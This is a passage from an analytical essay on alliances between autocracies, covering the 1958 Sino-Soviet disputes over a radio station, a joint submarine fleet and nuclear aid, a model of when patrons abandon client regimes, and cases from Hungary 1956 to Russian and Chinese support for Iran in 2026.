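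China's leaders saw the Soviet proposal for a jointly funded station as a threat to their sovereignty. Peng (1958), in *Report, Peng Dehuai to Mao Zedong and the CCP Central Committee (Excerpt)*, warned that the Soviets were insisting on joint investment and advised letting Soviet experts survey the sites before settling who would pay for and operate the station. Mao (1958), in *Remarks, Mao Zedong, Concerning the Soviet Request*, answered two days later that China must pay for everything in cash, including the Soviet equipment, and could then share the use of the station. He added that if the Soviets applied heavy pressure, China should let the matter drag on.

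The two sides then exchanged several versions of the terms.

| Date in 1958 | Proposed by | Who would pay | Who would own or run the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Malinovsky | Soviet Union 70%, China 30% | Joint construction, ownership left open |
| 12 June | Peng | China | Joint use, with China intending to be sole owner |
| 11 July | Soviet draft treaty | Joint construction | Joint management |
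| Later in July | Chinese revisions | China | China, with joint use |
| 31 July | Khrushchev, in Beijing | Soviet credit, partly repayable | China, with use on equal terms |
| 31 July | Mao, in reply | China, without credit | China, with joint use |

Peng put the cost of the station at 110 million roubles, 70 million of which would have come from the Soviet Union. China was poor, and the Soviet navy needed the station more than China did, but Mao refused the money because he thought a share of the investment would give the Soviets a claim to ownership, as in Stalin's joint companies. By the end of July Khrushchev had accepted Chinese ownership, and the two disagreed only about whether Mao would take the money. Mao said that if Khrushchev insisted on assistance, China would not build the station at all. They reached an agreement before Khrushchev left, which apparently included Soviet loans.

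### The submarine fleet

The second dispute began on 28 June 1958, when Zhou Enlai wrote to Khrushchev asking for the designs of new types of submarine. By Mao's count, Soviet naval advisers had suggested four times that China ask Moscow for help in building a navy. On 21 July the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, gave Mao Khrushchev's reply, which proposed that the two countries create a submarine fleet together. Yudin explained that Soviet submarines could not easily reach the open ocean, because the Black Sea and the Baltic had no free outlets and enemies could watch the routes from Murmansk and Vladivostok. China, he said, had a long coast with good harbours.

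Mao sent for Yudin again the next day. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958), a translation of the Chinese record, he complained that he had neither slept nor eaten. "You never trust the Chinese! You only trust the Russians!" he said. He asked sarcastically why the Soviets didn't extend joint ownership to the army, industry, agriculture and schools, and said they could take the whole coast and leave him a guerrilla force. He withdrew the request for submarines and said China would do without Soviet help on this for ten thousand years if it came with any political condition.

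Yudin's proposal, as Mao described it, would have given each side half the ownership. Mao said that joint ownership was a political issue and that the Soviets could help as advisers. Though angry, he was more flexible about command in wartime, when the Soviet Union could use all of China's ports and bases if Soviet troops on Chinese soil served under Chinese command. Chinese troops on Soviet soil would serve under Soviet command, at least as long as they did not outnumber Soviet troops. He wanted a treaty giving China the right to use Vladivostok, even if it never did, because that would make the two countries equal. He would accept none of these arrangements in peacetime.

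Mao trusted the Soviet Union enough to let its army into China during a war against a common enemy, but not enough to share ownership of boats in peacetime. He also told Yudin that China would be at a disadvantage if the Soviets gave it everything it asked for, because refusals made it work harder. This is the fear of dependence that the third premise of the argument from distrust attributes to autocracies. Mao, who led the weaker ally, expressed it while Soviet aid was flowing well. On 24 July, two days after his outburst, 1,357 Chinese soldiers completed a course in surface-to-surface missiles that Soviet instructors had begun in January and the Chinese had later continued on their own.

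Khrushchev flew to Beijing in secret. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, Hall of Huaizhentan [Beijing]* (1958), the Soviet record of his talk with Mao on 31 July, he denied that his government had ever intended a joint fleet. He said two countries could not own a fleet together because no one could fight a war under two commanders. He blamed Yudin for garbling instructions on a subject Yudin did not understand, but accepted part of the blame for choosing him. Mao objected that seven or eight people had heard the proposal, and that Yudin had repeated it to other Chinese leaders and changed "joint fleet" to "joint construction" only when they criticised him.

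Khrushchev then asked whether Yudin had said there would be no help without a joint fleet. Mao admitted that Yudin had not, and that this was only the "essence of his words". The condition that offended Mao most was therefore his own inference. The inference was reasonable, since he remembered the joint companies and had just read Malinovsky's letters about the radio station, and Khrushchev had good reason to disown the proposal once it had failed. Khrushchev did say that he had told Yudin how useful China's coast would be for submarine warfare against the United States. Most likely he proposed shared use in loose terms, Yudin presented it as shared ownership, and Mao took it as a demand like Stalin's.

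In *Nikita S. Khrushchev's secret negotiations with Mao Zedong in July‒August 1958*, Pantsov and Pivovarov (2024) blame both sides for the 1958 quarrel. Mao resented military cooperation that would let the Soviets control the technology they supplied, China's strategic weapons and any joint force. Soviet diplomacy was clumsy, and Mao was rude to Khrushchev because he overestimated how much the Soviet Union depended on Chinese support. The quarrel was still limited. The Wilson Center Digital Archive describes the atmosphere as fully relaxed when the two discussed world affairs the next day (*Second Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with Mao Zedong*, 1958).

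On the first day, Khrushchev had also raised Mao's complaints about Soviet specialists. The complaints had alarmed him, and he had written to propose recalling all of the specialists. Mao wanted to keep them and said he had criticized only a few military and security advisers, not the economic experts.

### From Taiwan to the withdrawal of the experts

On 23 August 1958, three weeks after Khrushchev went home, Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. Mao had not consulted Moscow, although the United States was Taiwan's ally and a war might have obliged the Soviet Union to fight. Khrushchev publicly offered China nuclear protection but complained to Mao that he never knew what his ally would do the next day. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev later wrote that Khrushchev stopped the nuclear aid because he feared China would drag him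 into a conflict with the whole West. Snyder would have called this a fear of entrapment. Mao had the opposite fear, that the Soviets would settle with the Americans at his expense. The Soviets were already negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, which could have stopped China from developing its own bomb.

A dispute over a missile then worsened relations. During the air battles a Taiwanese plane fired an American Sidewinder, a new heat-seeking missile, which landed in China without exploding. Soviet advisers heard of it and Moscow asked to examine it. The Chinese did not answer at first, then said that they were still studying it. In retaliation Khrushchev withheld technical material on the R-12, a medium-range missile he had promised. The Chinese handed over the Sidewinder months later, badly reassembled and without its heat sensor. The repeated game described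 earlier assumes that each side can recognise a betrayal, but the Soviets could not tell whether the Chinese had lost the sensor or kept it.

Khrushchev had assured Zhou in April 1958 that the model bomb would arrive quickly. The Soviets now asked the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for it, declared the finished storeroom inadequate, and approved it after the Chinese strengthened it. According to a Russian oral history, the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while nobody gave the order to move it. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership approved a letter postponing delivery for two years. They wrote that the transfer might ruin the test-ban talks if Western governments learned of it, and that China would not have the material for a bomb within those two years anyway. The Chinese code-named their own bomb project 596, after the year and month of the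 refusal.

Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev meant this as a warning and did not intend to end military aid. In February 1959, while still angry about the Sidewinder, his government had agreed to sell China the designs for five types of naval vessel and two types of missile. The warning worked badly. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, called the decision a blunder because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no leverage over it. Once the Soviets had carried out their threat, China had little left to lose by defying them.

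Relations worsened after an angry meeting between the two leaderships in Beijing in October 1959. Soviet officials slowed deliveries. In March 1960 they tightened the secrecy rules for scientists working abroad, after the KGB reported that Chinese researchers had tried to get secrets from a visiting Soviet academician while showing him little of their own laboratories. In July the Soviet government announced that it was recalling its experts from China.

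Beijing later claimed that Moscow had withdrawn 1,390 experts, torn up 343 contracts and supplementary agreements, and scrapped 257 science and technology projects. Historians generally repeat these numbers, but they come from one side in a propaganda war. If the 1,390 experts were the same kinds of people as the 2,419 specialists of 1958, more than a thousand had left before the withdrawal. Counts of the nuclear experts differ even more widely. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry over the years, while the total in Russian sources is 640.

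The effect on the nuclear programme is clearer. All its Soviet specialists had gone home by 23 August 1960, and most took their blueprints with them. Of the 30 nuclear projects the Soviets had promised to help build, only nine were complete that September, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Where Chinese engineers had not mastered the key technology, they often had to start over.

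### The bomb and the border

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, using uranium from the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which five Soviet installers had left in July 1960. Shen and Xia judge that the Soviet withdrawal may have delayed the test but did not prevent it, and that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. After the Soviet Union withdrew its people and documents, China could still use what its physicists had learned and the technology it could operate by itself.

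Two days before the test, Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power. Zhou Enlai went to Moscow in November to see whether the new leaders would change course. At a reception there Malinovsky, apparently drunk, suggested to a Chinese marshal that the Chinese should get rid of Mao as the Soviets had got rid of Khrushchev. The visit achieved nothing. Personal dislike between Mao and Khrushchev had made the quarrel worse, but the quarrel clearly had other causes.

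In the years that followed, both sides moved more troops to their shared border. On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty men. A larger battle followed on 15 March, and another clash in Xinjiang in August. Soviet officials signaled that they were considering a strike on China's nuclear sites, and in October Mao and other leaders left Beijing for fear of an attack. The 1950 treaty, in which the two countries had promised to defend each other, remained legally in force until 1980.

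### Explaining the break

Lorenz Lüthi's *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008) treats ideology as the main cause of the split. Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956 and wanted to live in peace with the capitalist powers, while Mao was moving towards the radical policies of the Great Leap Forward and needed Stalin's reputation more or less intact. Mao told Yudin that he had kept quiet about such disagreements so as not to weaken Khrushchev. But these differences were already sharp in 1956, and the Soviets still made their most generous offer in October 1957. Ideology explains the bitterness after 1959 much better than it explains when the cooperation began to fail. By the 1960s Mao was accusing opponents in his own party of "revisionism", so reconciling with Moscow would have deprived him of a way to attack them.

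Sergey Radchenko argues in *Two Suns in the Heavens* (2009) that China would not accept the lower place in an unequal alliance, and that Soviet leaders could not bring themselves to treat it as an equal. The minutes of July 1958 strongly support him. Mao complained that Mikoyan behaved like a father visiting his son, and that relations between communist parties resembled those between cats and mice. The quarrel does not seem to have been about money, since Mao was turning it down. He and Khrushchev also took only an afternoon to agree on who would own the station, which suggests that Mao cared less about the terms than about the Soviets' habit of assuming they could set them.

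*Mao and the Sino-Soviet Partnership* (2015) traces the trouble to relations between ruling parties. Communist governments dealt with one another mainly through their parties, which were supposed to share one correct line under one leader. Unlike ordinary states, they had no settled rules for disagreement between equals. In Beijing, Khrushchev defended himself by saying that a joint fleet would have gone against party principles. He could appeal to solidarity, but the two parties had no forum for settling a dispute about what solidarity required.

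In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the American international relations scholar Stephen Walt had argued more generally that sharing an ideology usually helps states a little to stay allied, unless the ideology calls on its followers to form a single movement with one centre. Regimes that hold such an ideology base their right to rule on its truth. A capital with the authority to interpret it can therefore strip other rulers of their legitimacy by decree, and two capitals that both claim that authority threaten each other. Monarchs avoid this problem because one king's claim to his throne does not require another king's obedience.

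Communist history fits Walt's claim well. Yugoslavia broke with Moscow in 1948, Albania in 1961 and China at about the same time. Albania then broke with China, and in 1979 China invaded communist Vietnam. Most of the communist allies that stayed loyal to the Soviet Union were within reach of its army. In 1957 Mao had insisted that the socialist camp needed a head, which should be the Soviet Union. The idea of a single centre therefore did not make the split inevitable, but it meant that any serious policy disagreement would become a dispute about who had the right to decide.

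Walt's explanation and Radchenko's are hard to separate because, in a movement with one centre, questions of rank and doctrine are nearly the same. Neither explanation leaves much room for distrust as the original cause. Better information would not have produced agreement on the radio station, since Mao understood the Soviet terms well enough and refused them. Distrust mattered more over Taiwan and the Sidewinder, when each government was guessing what the other would do next.

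If Walt is right, the split is an imperfect guide to present-day autocracies, because few of them claim to lead a movement that others must obey. Russia's dependence on China today raises the old questions about control over technology, but the two countries no longer compete over who interprets Marxism correctly.

### What the split did to the survival of regimes

The split ended the joint projects and turned the two allies into enemies, but it brought down neither regime. The Communist Party of the Soviet Union ruled until 1991, three decades after it recalled its experts from China, and the Chinese party still governs. The Chinese party stayed in power even though tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, while the alliance was collapsing.

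It is unclear whether the two regimes would have been safer together. In the 1970s the Soviet Union kept roughly a quarter of its army's divisions facing China, at great expense, and the split allowed Richard Nixon to bring China closer to the United States. Perhaps a united bloc would have outlasted 1991, but Soviet rule failed for many other reasons, and China may have gained from the break because it was no longer a Soviet ally when the Soviet Union collapsed. The wider record does not settle the question either. Of the three communist countries that had broken with Moscow, China kept its regime, while Albania and Yugoslavia lost theirs. Cuba, Vietnam and Laos all relied on Soviet aid into the late 1980s, and their regimes survived.

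The alliance lasted only about ten years, but it may also have strengthened the Chinese regime permanently. Soviet advisers worked inside the Ministry of Public Security, which ran the police, and the 156 projects gave the new government much of its heavy industry. These gains remained after the advisers left. This counts against the first premise of the argument from distrust, since a few years of intensive help seem to have been enough to leave a durable regime, even though hostility followed. However, China's party had also won its own civil war and would probably have been hard to dislodge anyway.

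The rivalry sometimes protected small communist regimes. Albania's ruler, Enver Hoxha, had sided with Stalin in 1948 against Yugoslavia, which had been close to absorbing his country, and he executed his chief pro-Yugoslav rival the next year. When Khrushchev made peace with Yugoslavia, Hoxha feared for his position, and in 1960 he took China's side. The Soviets cut off aid, withdrew their experts and left the submarine base at Vlorë that both navies used, taking eight of its twelve submarines. Albania kept the other four. Mao had refused to risk this kind of dispute over joint property. China replaced much of the lost Soviet aid with grain and credits. Hoxha later fell out with Beijing over its opening to the United States, and in 1978 China stopped its aid and withdrew its experts.

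China and the Soviet Union might have replaced North Korea's Kim Il Sung if they had trusted each other. He learned in 1956 that their cooperation could endanger him. That August, opponents in his party tried to curb his power, and he purged them. The next month Mikoyan and Peng Dehuai flew to Pyongyang together and made him reinstate them. As relations between the two patrons worsened, both began to seek his support, and he was able to finish the purge without interference. In July 1961 he signed a defence treaty with the Soviet Union and, five days later, another with China. He leaned towards China for several years, lost Soviet aid as a result, and repaired relations with Moscow after Khrushchev's fall.

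Both rulers depended on a second patron that was rich enough to help and had a reason to embarrass the first. Hoxha's regime lost that patron, China, in 1978 and found no replacement. Albania became one of the poorest and most isolated countries in Europe, but one-party rule lasted until the end of 1990.

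## When patrons abandon their clients

Hoxha lost both his patrons through quarrels over doctrine and rank. More often, a patron and its client are on good terms until the client's rule is in danger, and the patron has to decide only then whether the client is worth saving.

### What a client is worth

Suppose a client regime is worth b a year to its patron, in military bases, votes at the United Nations, trade or a quiet border. The regime is in trouble, and the help it needs would cost c now and save it with probability p. If it survives, the patron gets b next year, the year after that and so on. With w as in the repeated game between the two neighbours, the benefits add up to

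bw + bw² + bw³ + … = bw/(1 − w).

The patron gets them only if the help works, so it keeps helping while

c < p·b·w/(1 − w).

If b is 1 and w is 0.9025, the right-hand side is 9.26p, where p is the chance of success the patron sees. A patron facing a cost of 3 stays if that chance is above about 32 per cent. It stays at 50 per cent, when it expects 4.6 in return, and leaves at 20 per cent, when it expects 1.9. The rule does not include what the patron has already spent, so a government that has armed a client for forty years may still have reason to abandon it within a week if the client's army has started to flee.

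The chance p is how much the help raises the regime's odds of survival, so a patron has as little reason to help a regime that would probably survive alone as one that is doomed. The value b is what the patron would lose if the regime fell, which may be much less than the regime is worth to it. If a successor would lease out the same naval base and be worth 0.6 a year, b is only 0.4, and the patron leaves even at p = 0.5 (0.5 × 0.4 × 9.26 = 1.9). The cost c includes risks. If sending troops costs 1 and carries a 2 per cent chance of a great-power war that would cost 200, c is 5, and the patron stays out.

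A patron can apply the rule to each kind of help separately. Satellite photographs that cost 0.1 and raise the client's chances by five percentage points are worth 0.46. A patron may therefore send photographs while refusing to send troops.

Historical cases can illustrate the rule but hardly test it, because nobody can measure b or p for a real client and it is easy to pick values afterwards that fit whatever happened.

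### Eastern Europe in 1989

The Warsaw Pact of 1955 bound its members to help one another against an armed attack in Europe, but the treaty had no clause about revolts. Eastern Europe's communist governments relied on the Soviet practice of intervening, as in Hungary in 1956, to protect them from their own people. In 1968 Soviet and other Pact armies crushed the reforms in Czechoslovakia, and Brezhnev then claimed a duty to defend socialism in any country where it was in danger.

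Soviet leaders had privately given up on sending troops to save allied governments well before 1989. On 10 December 1981, when the trade union Solidarity was challenging Poland's government, the Politburo agreed not to send troops. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, accepted that Solidarity might take power. Poland's ruler, Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law three days later with his own forces. Many Poles still feared a Soviet invasion, so the Soviet promise to defend his government continued to protect it even though Soviet leaders no longer intended to keep that promise.

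In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that every country should be free to choose its own system, and announced that he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. When crowds in Leipzig and Berlin defied the East German government the next autumn, the more than 300,000 Soviet soldiers still in the country stayed in their barracks. By the end of 1989 communist parties had lost or were giving up their monopoly of power in all six of the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies.

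Those soldiers could almost certainly have kept East Germany's rulers in office for a time, so p was high. But the clients had become less valuable to the Soviet Union, and saving them would now do it more harm. It had long sold its allies oil and gas below world prices. The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous estimated the hidden subsidies at about $87 billion between 1960 and 1980, though others thought this far too high. Nuclear weapons had also made buffer states less necessary. Shooting demonstrators would have endangered the Western credits and arms agreements that Gorbachev needed for his reforms. If a client takes more each year than it returns, b is negative, and saving it is not worthwhile however high p is.

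This accounting leaves out Gorbachev, who disliked using force and seems to have expected reformed communist parties to win enough support to govern without it. A patron can abandon a client unintentionally if it misjudges how weak the client is.

### Syria in December 2024

Russia's air force entered the Syrian civil war in September 2015 to keep Bashar al-Assad in power, while Iran sent advisers and encouraged Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia it sponsors, to fight on the ground. In return Russia got an air base at Hmeimim and, under a 2017 agreement, use of the port of Tartus for 49 years. The arrangement kept Assad in power for nine years.

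On 27 November 2024 Syrian rebels attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December. Russian aircraft bombed the rebels, but Moscow sent no large reinforcements, and Iran began pulling out its officers before the rebels took the capital. Russia let the regime fall but flew Assad to Moscow and gave him asylum.

Putin said on 19 December 2024 that 350 fighters had entered Aleppo and that 30,000 government and allied troops had withdrawn almost without a fight. He had an obvious motive for blaming Assad, but a regime that lost its capital in eleven days cannot have resisted very hard. Air power can support an army but cannot replace one, so the chance that Russian intervention would save Assad collapsed when his soldiers stopped fighting. Russia was also occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Hezbollah, another of Assad's allies, had just lost its leader and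 many of its fighters in a war with Israel.

Russia's bases in Syria depended less on Assad than they had seemed to. Putin received Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, at the Kremlin in October 2025, with Russian troops still at Hmeimim. Kurlantzick writes in *The Iran War Is Highlighting—and Expanding—Authoritarian Collaboration*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the network of autocracies could not save Assad. That was probably true by December 2024, but Russia also had less to lose from his fall than it had said.

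### Venezuela in January 2026

Putin and Nicolás Maduro signed a strategic partnership treaty in Moscow in May 2025 that contained no promise to fight. China had called its relationship with Venezuela an "all-weather" partnership since 2023 and had lent the country tens of billions of dollars, mostly for repayment in oil. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Russia and China condemned the raid but took no further action that is publicly known. Cuba, which is much poorer than either, said 32 Cubans had died in the attack.

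The raid lasted only a few hours, so no decision in Moscow or Beijing that night could have changed the result. Useful help had to arrive beforehand, and Russia had sold Venezuela air-defence missiles years earlier. Sending Russian or Chinese crews with orders to fire at American aircraft would have meant accepting a war with the United States, close to American territory, to protect a ruler thousands of kilometres away.

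Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of the ruling group kept their posts while Washington pressed them over the country's oil. Judged by whether the regime survived, this was not a clear failure for the patrons. But the country's leaders now had to please the United States, which made Venezuela a much less valuable client for Moscow and Beijing.

### Iran before the war of 2026

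Putin and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a strategic partnership treaty in January 2025, but Lawfare notes that it does not oblige Russia to defend Iran. When Israel attacked Iran that June and the United States joined in, Russia gave no military help. Manara Magazine (2025) attributes this partly to Russia's trade and investment ties with the Gulf monarchies, which were relieved to see Iran's nuclear programme set back.

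A deserted client may move closer to its patron. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's twelve-day war with Israel has pushed Tehran deeper into Moscow's arms* (2025) reports new agreements between the two countries on weapons and nuclear power. The Middle East Institute (2026) reports that Russia signed a deal after the war to build eight nuclear power plants in Iran. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the war had convinced Tehran that it had no better partners than Russia and China. Manara Magazine describes Iran as turning mainly to China. These accounts are compatible, since a government with few friends can seek support from both.

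### How far Russia and China went in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How America's Adversaries Have Stopped Fighting Alone* (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026) calls the first reactions of Russia and China relatively muted. Russia offered to mediate, but neither side accepted, and Pakistan hosted the talks. The attackers also damaged Russian interests directly, destroying the Caspian port of Bandar Anzali, a hub of Russian-Iranian trade, and striking four times at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which Russian technicians run (Smagin, 2026, *Russia Is Meddling for Meddling's Sake in the Middle East*). Russia evacuated almost all its nationals and protested.

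Neither patron entered the war. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which InoSMI published in Russian as *"Ось потрясений" вступает в бой* (2026), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Richard Fontaine argue that neither needed to, because intelligence, technology, components, and diplomatic and economic support could give Iran what it needed.

It is harder to establish how much of this help arrived. The Times of Israel's *Russia said assisting Iran with technologies for intercontinental ballistic missiles* reports that Russia denies having sent military aid since the strikes began. *Russia pledges support to Iran amid war with US* (Powers, 2026) reports that Putin publicly told Pezeshkian on 1 September that Russia was supplying Iran with "necessary goods". He did not say whether they included weapons. The Middle East Institute reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed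 that Russia was helping Iran. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told Congress in July that Russia and China were both "enabling, at different levels, some of the things Iran is doing". A few days later, President Trump said he did not know that they were.

By November Trump no longer denied the help but called it trivial. ABC Color's *Trump dice que la ayuda rusa y china a Irán es "poca cosa"* (2026) describes a Fox News interview in which he said the United States knew exactly what Russia and China were contributing, and that it was "peanuts". He was about to meet Xi and Putin and had reason to play it down. But officials of a government at war with Iran agree that some help arrived, and that is about all outsiders can treat as confirmed.

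The details come from intelligence services, leaks and unnamed officials. Ukraine says that Russian satellites photographed the British-American base on Diego Garcia, an American base in Qatar and a NATO base in Turkey before Iran attacked them. Ukraine benefits if Washington sees the wars in Ukraine and Iran as one, so independent support for its claims is important. American and European officials provide some by also describing Russian targeting intelligence. Smagin says that in March Russia began supplying Iran with Geran drones, its improved version of the Shaheds that Tehran had sent for use against Ukraine. In his account, they were the first weapon Russia had exported to Iran since 2022 that could directly hurt American and Israeli forces.

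It is unclear whether Russia has delivered larger weapons to Iran. The two countries had agreed in outline on Su-35 fighters and shoulder-fired Verba anti-aircraft missiles. In April, Smagin found no confirmation that either had arrived. In June, the Middle East Institute wrote that Russia was still delivering fighter jets. A newspaper commentary republished in September by the Greek news site Dnews (2026) lists Verbas among the weapons Russia had supplied. Neither source cites evidence of a delivery.

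In September the Financial Times described a secret Russian missile project called C430L. Its report drew on leaked letters, travel records and an analysis of patents, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian specialists aiding Iran's development of supersonic cruise missiles, FT reports* (2026). Russian engineers had been helping Iran since 2023 with ramjets, engines that keep a cruise missile flying at several times the speed of sound. Iran built and flight-tested such an engine, and the two sides were still discussing a next stage in June 2026. The Financial Times found no evidence that a missile from the project had entered service. The work began well before the war, at a time when Russia needed Iranian drones, so it looks more like an exchange between partners than a rescue.

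Around the start of December, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian specialists were also helping Iran build the RD-250, a Soviet engine for intercontinental missiles. According to American officials cited in Infokava's *Russia helping Iran build engine for intercontinental missiles, WSJ reports*, Russia had not helped with guidance or with protecting a warhead from the heat of re-entry, and some of them thought the Kremlin was in no hurry to do so. Soviet leaders limited their help with China's bomb in much the same way.

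China's role is less clear, because Chinese companies may act without orders. US Defense Intelligence Agency officials said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had planned strikes using AI-labelled pictures of American bases that a Chinese satellite firm had published. On 17 July an unusually accurate Iranian missile killed three American soldiers at an air base in Jordan. Kendall-Taylor and Fontaine report that American officials later learned that Chinese organisations had supplied Iran with high-quality images of the base before the strike. They write only that the images could have helped with the targeting. CNN, citing people familiar with American intelligence, reported that Beijing was preparing to send air-defence systems through third countries to hide their origin. Kurlantzick also lists satellite navigation, radar and electronic warfare equipment among China's support, and thinks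 its purchases of Iranian oil gave Iran's government critical cash.

That cash proved unreliable. Since September, China's small independent refineries have stopped buying Iranian oil shipped by sea because they fear American interception or sanctions, according to Lebanon24's *إيران تراجع رهاناتها… هل خذلتها روسيا والصين؟* (2026), an Arabic summary of an analysis by the exile broadcaster Iran International.

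### Why they stopped there

Most of this fits a patron that helps when the risk or sacrifice is small and refuses when it is large. Trump said in the Fox interview that sending warships to Iran would be war, so ships would have carried a risk that satellite images evidently did not. Smagin thinks the Kremlin was testing how far it could go without angering the United States, Israel and the Gulf states too much. UNN's *Russia is helping Iran in its confrontation with the US and Israel* (2026) summarises a Le Monde report that Russia could not spare some air-defence systems and missiles because it needed them in Ukraine. It sold more grain instead, and Iran's purchases rose by 70 per cent in the first eight months of the year.

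Russia also gained from the fighting, whatever happened to its client. Oil prices rose, and defending against Iran's drones used up interceptors that might otherwise have gone to Ukraine. Politico reported that Moscow had offered to stop sharing intelligence with Iran if Washington and its allies would stop sharing it with Ukraine. So far as is known, Washington did not accept. A client whose patron makes such an offer must expect the patron to trade away its help eventually.

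On the other hand, the collapse of Iran's government would have deprived Russia of a partner and set a precedent it feared. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, which ended with Muammar Gaddafi's death, deepened Russian and Iranian fears of Western-led regime change. Kendall-Taylor and Fontaine think that Maduro's capture and Khamenei's killing have revived those fears in Beijing and Pyongyang too. If so, all of these governments have more reason to keep clients in power, though not yet enough to fight the United States.

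The Islamic Republic was still in power at the start of December 2026. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes a ceasefire in April, an agreement in June that soon broke down, and a standoff in which Iran obstructed the Strait of Hormuz and the American navy blockaded Iranian ports. Newsit's *Ιράν σε ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports an unprecedented fall in the currency. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that did not mention Iran. Mohammad Javad Zarif, a pragmatist and former foreign minister, said afterwards that nobody would defend Iran in war or peace. The editor of *Javan*, a hardline newspaper linked to the Revolutionary Guards, complained that Tehran alone bore the burden of the confrontation.

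Yet Iran's government did not turn away from its patrons. Pezeshkian went to Moscow in October, and according to Chatham House's *The war is pushing Iran closer to Russia* (2026), Tehran sees closer cooperation with Russia as key to its short-term survival and long-term deterrence.

Kurlantzick takes the war as proof that autocrats can survive with help from other autocracies. That may be right, but Iran had other advantages. It makes many of its own missiles and drones, it can close a strait that carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and its enemies did not try to occupy it. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that support from Iran's allies was not enabling it to rebuild its arsenal. Iran might well have survived without its patrons, but their help made the war more expensive for the United States, which is what a regime trying to outlast its enemies needs.

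### Where help held

When Hungarians rose against their government on 23 October 1956, Soviet troops entered Budapest the next day but did not restore order. On 30 October the Soviet leadership agreed to negotiate and to consider withdrawing. It reversed itself on 31 October, and a full invasion began on 4 November. Around 700 Soviet soldiers and 2,500 Hungarians died. János Kádár, whom the Soviets installed, ruled until 1988.

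The Soviet reversal on Hungary shows that a patron can come close to abandoning a client before rescuing it. According to notes taken by a party official, Vladimir Malin, Khrushchev argued that leaving Hungary would encourage the Western powers, two of which were about to attack Egypt. The American secretary of state had said publicly that his country did not see Eastern European states as potential military allies, which made a wider war unlikely. The case is weak evidence about trust between autocracies, however, because the Soviet Union dominated Hungary.

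Belarus needed much less Russian help in 2020. Alexander Lukashenko claimed 80 per cent of the vote in the presidential election of 9 August, and enormous protests followed. On 27 August Putin said that, at Lukashenko's request, he had formed a reserve of Russian police to go in if the situation got out of control. In September he promised a loan of 1.5 billion dollars. Lukashenko's own police beat and arrested protesters, and the Russian reserve never had to cross the border. Lukashenko later gave Russia support in return, most obviously by letting its troops invade Ukraine from Belarus in February 2022.

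North Korea, the weaker partner, sent troops to help Russia in its war with Ukraine. In June 2024 Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a treaty in which each promised military help without delay if the other came under armed attack. Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region in August, and North Korean soldiers arrived in the autumn. Dnews reports that there were 12,000 or more of them at Kursk, and that North Korea has since delivered 120 ballistic missiles with 90 of its own operators. South Korea's intelligence service estimated in 2025 that about 2,000 of the soldiers had died.

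Putin's rule was not in danger at Kursk, so North Korea was helping him fight a war more than rescuing him. This is still the clearest recent case of one autocracy keeping a written promise to fight for another. Kim received money, oil and military technology, and he does not have to answer to the families of the dead, so losses that would bring down a democratic government do him little harm. Ukraine was in no position to strike North Korea, and Ukraine's backers were unlikely to do so.

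### What separates a rescue from a desertion

| Case | Patron's distance | Patron's other wars | Did the client's own forces resist? | Risk of fighting a great power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1956 | Troops inside | None | Barely | Low | Rescue by invasion |
| Eastern Europe, 1989 | Troops inside | None after leaving Afghanistan in February | Mostly not | Low | Desertion |
| Belarus, 2020 | Shared border | Low-level fighting in eastern Ukraine | Yes | Low | Rescue with money and a threat |
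| Syria, 2024 | Far, with bases inside | Ukraine | Mostly not | Low | Desertion, asylum for the ruler |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Very far | Ukraine, for Russia | Briefly | High | Desertion |
| Iran, 2026 | Across the Caspian for Russia, far for China | Ukraine, for Russia | Yes | High | Limited help, regime in place |
| Russia at Kursk, 2024 | Shared border, but far from the front | None | Yes | Moderate | Troops sent |

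The risk of fighting a great power is the most consistent of these differences. No patron in the table fought the United States or sent its own soldiers to a client that the United States was attacking. This pattern rests on only two or three cases, but it also held through most of the Cold War. The main exception is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, when American troops were approaching China's own border.

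A client's willingness to fight matters most when the patron is far away. Assad needed soldiers on the ground for Russian aircraft to support, and Lukashenko's police made the Russian reserve unnecessary. Hungary's government could collapse and still return to power because a Soviet army was already in the country. Other wars also limit what a patron can spare. Borshchevskaya of the Washington Institute expects that a pause in the fighting in Ukraine would free Russia to give Iran more and better help. North Korea could spare troops because it had a large idle army and no other war.

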